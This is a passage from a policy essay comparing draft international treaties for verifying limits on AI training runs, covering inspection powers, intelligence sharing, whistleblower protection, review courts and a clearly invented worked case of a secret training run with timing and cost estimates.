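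The article borrows the nuclear treaties' rule that states may not interfere with one another's national technical means. In those treaties the rule mostly protected satellite cameras, but the draft's definition includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites. The rule is much harder to interpret for computer networks. If American hackers entered a Chinese data centre to look for a forbidden training run, would China break the treaty by shutting them out? The draft limits national technical means to uses consistent with international law, which may exclude such hacking. A treaty would have to settle the point, since every data centre needs to keep out intruders.

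#### Everything goes to both capitals

The United States and China would also run their own verification programmes, built on their intelligence services. To support these, the Technical Body must give both governments all the information it receives or generates, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either. This is understandable, since neither government would stake its security on the conclusions of a body it suspected of holding something back.

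However, the rule would give states strong reason not to share secrets with the Technical Body. If Japan learned of a hidden cluster of chips in China and reported it, the body would have to pass the report to Beijing, which could move the chips and look for Japan's source. Japan would do better to tell Washington privately. American intelligence would have the same reason to avoid the body whenever it suspected China, so intelligence agencies would share the best tips with each other, outside the treaty's records. UNMOVIC had the opposite rule, under which it received intelligence but shared none in return.

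Whistleblowers would face a greater danger. The same article requires the Technical Body to protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it also requires the body to hand over everything it receives, and it does not specify which duty prevails. Even with the name removed, a report about one laboratory's secret project might have only a few possible authors. An engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco would want a clearer promise of protection. The simplest fix would be to exempt whistleblowers' reports and tips about a Council member from the duty to share with that member.

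#### Who could order an inspection

A challenge inspection would need consensus in the Council, so China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. If the Council agreed to an inspection, the inspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. Both that state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors.

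The United States and China could each veto an inspection. This veto matters less at declared sites, where inspectors from both countries would have to be present, and approve in writing, before any training run above 10²² FLOP could begin. It matters a great deal at undeclared sites, which were also the weak point in Iraq before 1991, because the two countries most capable of a secret project could refuse to have it inspected.

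#### Disputes and the use of force

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of breaking the agreement must notify that state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation isn't good enough, the Council can take up the case, ask the Technical Body for more documents and decide whether the state broke the agreement. It can then demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The article provides for no court or tribunal. Because the Council can act only by consensus, it presumably could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's vote.

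A state could act without waiting for the Council. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers and military strikes, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacker must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it need not publish its evidence. A government could thus bomb a data centre based on an intelligence report that nobody outside its own services had tested. Scher and colleagues hope that quick rulings will persuade states to wait, but this is least likely to work when the suspect sits on the Council.

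### An agency with fifteen votes

A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft shares much of its wording with the first but has a more conventional structure. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law. Their treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a technical staff and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

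No country could veto a challenge inspection. Eight of the 15 members could order one anywhere, including in the United States or China, up to 20 times a year in each country. Ten votes could remove the Director-General. The Agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it concluded that a run broke the treaty. It would then have to give all members enough information to judge the case for themselves. This arrangement is close to the open analysis that supporters of chartered bodies want, but it gives no government a routine view of its rivals' research.

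The Agency would still depend on states' secret services, which the drafters, like Scher and colleagues, call a key source. "Protective Actions" would also remain lawful, though the Council would have to review each one and report to the conference. Review by 15 governments is better than none, but five of them would be the countries most able to carry out such an attack. The draft does not provide for a tribunal at any stage.

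On paper this Agency is much fairer than the coalition, but it is less likely to be created, because Washington and Beijing would have to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into their most sensitive laboratories. The United States has insisted on excluding the IAEA from activities of direct national security significance, and the Agency's inspections would reach considerably further.

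### Filterability

The two drafts treat a data centre's secrets in opposite ways. The coalition's rules let both capitals see everything the Technical Body holds, while the Agency promises to be discreet. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a professor and the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that a promise of discretion is not enough. He asks for a property he calls filterability, meaning the monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

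Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they cannot secretly alter. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive selected records, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. In a filterable system, for example, a laboratory might prove that a run used 8 × 10²³ FLOP without revealing its code, its data or the run's purpose.

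Even a short answer can reveal more than it seems to. A year of such proofs would show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and an analyst could combine the dates with satellite pictures and job advertisements. Daley therefore wants engineers to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether the method would work for a whole agreement with a government trying to defeat it.

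He worries that AI will make the trade-off between transparency and security worse over time. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, so doubts about its compliance remain. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite those doubts to demand more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An argument about how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect could end the same way.

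Inspectors who use a filter also have to decide in advance which question the filtered data should answer, a drawback that Daley does not discuss at length. If they later suspect something else, such as a new training method that achieves more with less computation, the filter may have removed the data they need. In North Korea, inspectors learned about undeclared plutonium from particles that nobody had told them to look for. One solution is to leave the full records sealed in the laboratory and let inspectors run new queries on them later, with the operator able to see each query.

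| Proposal | Who collects | Who analyses | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Parties' intelligence services, inspectors, whistleblowers | The Technical Body, and separately Washington and Beijing | An Executive Council of two, by consensus | No court in the dispute procedure |
| If Anyone Builds It | The Agency, parties' intelligence services, whistleblowers | The Agency's staff | An Executive Council of 15, by majority | No court; the Council reviews attacks |
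| Daley | Companies, under national law | A jointly governed secretariat | The parties define breaches in advance; who judges unclear evidence is open | Open |

Other researchers have focused on technical methods. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad promises about AI into concrete, checkable claims. They distinguish verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. Their paper appeared on 24 November through the Safe AI Forum, and its authors include Chinese scholars such as Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, which makes it more useful to negotiators than a purely Western proposal. An earlier Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), had contributors from more than 20 institutions, including the Safe AI Forum, MIRI and the institute where one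 of Baker's co-authors works. The proposals come from a fairly small community, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

Scher and colleagues planned for whistleblowers' travel documents but left out a court. This is partly because they want rulings within days, though a court could still review those rulings afterwards. The choice of Council members probably matters more. The United States and China would each have a veto, so neither would need a court to protect it from the Council. Other states would need one badly, because the two could agree to send inspectors to Brazil or order it to hand over its chips, and Brazil would have no vote.

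### Regulators that already have powers

An AI treaty could build on existing law. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to their source code. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings additional duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

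Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. No weapons inspectorate can match this legal system's separate arrangements for collecting evidence, analysing it, deciding and reviewing. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market and excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret government training run.

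American states have also begun to act. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It protects employee whistleblowers, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. A state law that requires outside audits goes further, because a company cannot end the audit when it dislikes the results.

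Voluntary evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine what developers agree to show them, so companies can withhold the rest. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has the same weakness because it is also voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A foreign government could not rely on the accord as evidence that American companies are keeping a treaty. It could rely on the audits if Congress made them compulsory and required the auditors to send their reports to a regulator.

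An AI secretariat could receive records from national regulators and check a sample of them, as the IAEA does with each state's nuclear accounts. It would need this independent check because a regulator may be reluctant to expose its country's most valuable company.

Domestic courts could also handle much of the litigation. If a company thought an inspector had misread its records, it could challenge the resulting penalty at home, and the treaty body would handle only disputes between states. This would work best in Europe and the United States. China already makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but its courts are not independent of the Communist Party, and American negotiators would give their rulings little weight.

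### How far the IAEA is a model

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually imagine an agency that counts a scarce physical ingredient. The comparison is reasonable for hardware, because a few factories make most advanced chips, just as a few kinds of plant make plutonium and enriched uranium. Under the International Superintelligence Agency draft, states would submit a register of their chips, update it every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. IAEA inspectors would find this system familiar, including its main weakness, which is that even an accurate register of declared chips omits those a state never declared.

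The IAEA also provides a precedent for including Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The comparison with nuclear material becomes less helpful once the chips are running. Uranium enriched to 90% is suspicious wherever inspectors find it, but the same chips can train a forbidden model and answer customers' questions on the same day. Inspectors also found uranium particles in a Tehran warehouse that Iran had already cleared, whereas a chip carries no comparable trace of a training run once its operator has erased the records. A state caught with undeclared plutonium can surrender it, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can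 prove that every copy has been deleted.

The amount of computation that matters also falls over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that would have kept the 16 unmonitored chips busy for four years would take them about five months after two years of progress. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep lowering its limits. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could lower a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but the Council would have to agree to keep it lower after that. Either government could then restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

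Scher and colleagues compare their two-member Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's. The resemblance is slight, because no country has a veto on the IAEA's Board, which mostly judges states that have given up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to begin by inspecting the two most powerful countries in AI. For nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow never gave that job to an international agency and inspected each other instead.

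Washington and Beijing may well prefer to do the same and leave an international agency to inspect everyone else. Other governments would then have to accept limits on their own AI while relying on the two rivals' assurances that both were complying. These governments have some bargaining power, because the chip industry depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from the Netherlands and Japan. In return for controlling exports of chips and machines, they could ask for a seat on the Council, filtered results from American and Chinese data centres, and a tribunal open to any state that the Council accuses.

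## A worked case: an alleged secret training run

No treaty yet limits the size of AI training runs, so this case is invented. States A and B have accepted a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and have agreed to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s in declared buildings. An electrician then tells A's intelligence service that he has wired up about 1,000 H100s in a refrigerated warehouse near a port in B. B has declared no chips there, and the service believes B is using the H100s for a forbidden run.

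Days in this case count from the start of training. The electrician waits until he can send a message safely, and it reaches A on day 6.

### How long the run takes

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, and the chips never stop. The time needed to reach the limit is:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

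Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same precision. At 40% of that speed, reaching the limit takes about 12,900 chip-days.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW of power, or 1.2 kW each. The chip itself uses 0.7 kW, and the rest goes to other equipment and cooling. A B200 uses about 1 kW, so with the same proportion of overhead it would need about 1.7 kW.

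| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 | 1.2 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 | 12 MW |
| 1,000 B200s | 13 | 1.7 MW |
| 10,000 B200s | 1.3 | 17 MW |

B could also train with 8-bit numbers, which both chips process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. The draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so B would reach the limit in about half the time.

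A would not know any of this precisely. The electrician may have miscounted, and he cannot see what B has elsewhere. If B had three more warehouses like this one, the run would take about a week and would be almost over when his message arrived.

### Finding a megawatt from outside

A site with 1,000 H100s uses about as much power as a large hospital, a cold store or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that an outside observer could not distinguish such a site by its power use. It cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, not counting hospitals and cold stores. A satellite could show A that the warehouse gives off heat, but a real cold store does that too.

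Ten thousand chips in one place would be easier to find. By the same estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of this size, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips. B could therefore divide 10,000 chips among ten warehouses. Scher and Thiergart expect such split training to become feasible, and suggest a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. If the run took 30% longer instead, it would last just under four days, and no warehouse would draw more than 1.2 MW.

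Public trackers would probably not help. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes trackers that follow the very largest sites. Epoch AI, a research group that runs one of these trackers, acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

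Electricity records might help A check the tip. A real cold store uses more power on a hot afternoon than on a cool night, while chips in training draw about the same amount all day. But A would need records from B's power company, and B could avoid creating any by running its own generator. Wasil, Reed and colleagues write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a state could also hide a data centre inside a power plant, or bury it and pump the heat into a lake. They think rough energy measurements might catch only large violations.

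A therefore depends on people like the electrician. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that somebody would almost certainly report a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites, because technicians would have to visit each one. That seems right, but B could staff ten warehouses with a few dozen people it trusts.

### The informal route

On day 7, A's service shares the report with two allied services on condition that they keep it to themselves. By day 9 one of them has confirmed the report, though that service's source could be the same electrician.

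On day 10 a senior official in A privately warns her counterpart in B. If she gives the address, B's security service can find out who worked there. If she leaves it out, an innocent B cannot clear itself, because it does not know which building to open. Either way, a guilty B learns that it should hurry or move the chips.

A protests formally on day 13. No rule sets a deadline for the answer, and B replies on day 20 that the claim is a fabrication. A can impose sanctions, but they would take months to have an effect. To stop the run in the nine days left, A has to sabotage or bomb the warehouse.

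Scher and colleagues' draft would allow either as a last resort. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. If A had a seat on the Council, though, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

Attacks on data centres have already happened. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further harm.

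The informal route can be very fast. A could have attacked on day 7, with three weeks left, and no inspectorate could match that speed. But if the electrician had mistaken a bank's ordinary servers for H100s, nobody would have found out until A had destroyed them.

### The chartered route

Suppose instead that the treaty has an inspectorate with a secure register for tips, a right to enter any site within 24 hours and no veto for the accused state. No existing body has all three. If the inspectorate takes one step at a time, the case might go like this:

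| Day | Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A registers the tip | A stays silent to protect the electrician |
| 7–9 | Staff compare the tip with chip registers, customs records and power data | Several records repeat one person's mistake |
| 9–14 | B has five days to explain | B moves the chips |
| 15 | Inspectors enter | B refuses, or the treaty gives it a veto after all |
| 17 | Inspectors issue a provisional finding | They searched the wrong building |
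| 17–22 | B replies | B raises technical points that staff cannot settle in time |
| 24 | The governing body votes | Governments side with their allies |
| About 205–300 | A court finishes its review | The run ended long ago |

If nobody missed a deadline, the vote would come five days before a run on 1,000 H100s reached the limit. With 1,000 B200s, the run would pass the limit on day 13, while B was still writing its explanation. With 10,000 chips of either kind, it would pass the limit before the electrician's message arrived.

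Even if judicial review took six to nine months rather than Kadi's eleven years, it would not finish in time in any of these cases. A treaty that required review before anyone could act would therefore never stop a run of this size. But without review, an innocent state would have no independent way to correct a mistake.

### Pausing first and reviewing later

The inspectorate could save five days by asking for an explanation and calling for access at the same time. On day 9 it would order B to switch off any AI chips in the warehouse, and on day 10 inspectors would go in. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, foreign officials could watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before entry and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. B would find it hard to remove 1,000 H100s unseen, since they fill about 125 heavy servers. These checks would not stop B from sending the half-trained model to another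 site over a cable.

Inspectors would also not need to prove that a training run was under way. A thousand undeclared H100s would break the treaty whatever they were computing, and inspectors can recognise and count servers in a few hours. They could leave the harder task of finding out what the chips had been doing for later. The rule against undeclared chips gives the inspectorate more time too, because B must install the chips before it can start training. A tip about a delivery of 10,000 chips could arrive weeks before the run, and probably no other kind of tip could stop a run that lasts three days.

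Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand a "precautionary pause", in which a state turns off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets its Technical Body pause a declared run that shows worrying abilities, and a treaty could extend this power to suspected hidden runs. A pause is fairly easy to reverse because operators routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

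At a declared data centre, a full shutdown would also cut off customers. Chips in training usually exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so inspectors could instead restrict the fastest connections between groups of chips. This would make a large training run extremely slow while still letting customers get answers. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

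The International Court of Justice already separates urgent orders from final judgments. It can order provisional measures within weeks if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, and decide the case itself years later. An AI treaty could use similar rules:

- The head of the inspectorate orders a pause if staff think there is at least a 10% chance of a violation, and writes down the reasons that day.
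- The order ends as soon as inspectors find an innocent explanation, and after seven days in any case unless the governing body renews it.
- A court later reviews both the pause and any final finding, with a higher standard of proof for the finding.
- If the pause was unjustified, the inspectorate compensates the owner.

The electrician would be safer under this arrangement than if A had to present his report in an open hearing. If A refused to show the report to the judges, they would disregard it but still accept the inspectors' count of the chips. The visit could reveal the electrician as the source, so inspectors might visit five cold stores near the port on the same day. That would use a quarter of the 20 inspections the draft allows in one country each year.

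### What each mistake would cost

Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. At that price, a wrongful one-week pause of 1,000 chips would waste about $336,000 of computing, although the owner's customers might lose more. A wrongful air strike would destroy chips worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, and could also kill people and start a war.

Let p be the probability that the run is real and s the chance that a response stops it. M is the harm from a missed run and F the harm to an innocent state. Then:

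expected cost = p × (1 − s) × M + (1 − p) × F

Suppose the wrongful one-week pause costs one unit, a missed run costs 1,000 units, or about $336 million, and a wrongful strike costs 10,000. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier calculation, 17% for a single tip and 77% for three independent ones. It also includes a one-week pause of every AI chip in B, which governments might consider if a tip gave no address. If B had a million H100s, wrongly pausing them all would cost 1,000 units.

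| Response | Chance of stopping a real run | Cost if B is innocent | Expected cost at 17% | Expected cost at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the final finding | 30% | 0 | 119 | 539 |
| Pause the warehouse | 80% | 1 | 35 | 154 |
| Pause every AI chip in B | 80% | 1,000 | 864 | 384 |
| Bomb the warehouse | 90% | 10,000 | 8,317 | 2,377 |

Pausing the warehouse has the lowest expected loss at both probabilities. After a single tip, pausing the whole country is much worse than waiting, but after three independent tips it is better. The inspectorate should therefore require much stronger evidence for a national pause than for a local one.

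All these figures are guesses, and the harm from a missed run is the hardest to estimate. Pausing the warehouse on a single tip is better than waiting if a missed run would do more than about 10 units of harm. Bombing is better than pausing only if that harm exceeds about 490,000 units (about $160 billion) after one tip, or 30,000 units (about $10 billion) after three. The formula makes bombing look better than it is because it leaves out the deaths and retaliation that could follow a strike on a guilty state.

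People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone might well put the harm above both thresholds. But a single run that barely passes 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to be that dangerous, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. The greater danger is that B would go much further or use better training methods. Inspectors could look for signs of either during a pause, whereas an air strike might destroy the evidence.

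If pauses were easy to trigger, governments would also be tempted to use them to harass their rivals. Hostile governments could use 20 inspections a year, each with a one-week pause, to keep one site shut for 140 days. The treaty could limit the number of days each site can be paused and penalize accusers that knew their tips were false. That knowledge would be hard to prove, but judges could still see from the register which governments had repeatedly sent false tips.

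B might also defy the order and refuse to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993. The 80% in the table would then fall sharply, because the inspectorate has no troops to force their way in. But it could report the refusal to all the treaty's members by day 10, and they could respond to the refusal without first deciding whether to believe A's informant. A could still attack, but its allies could judge that decision on more than A's word.
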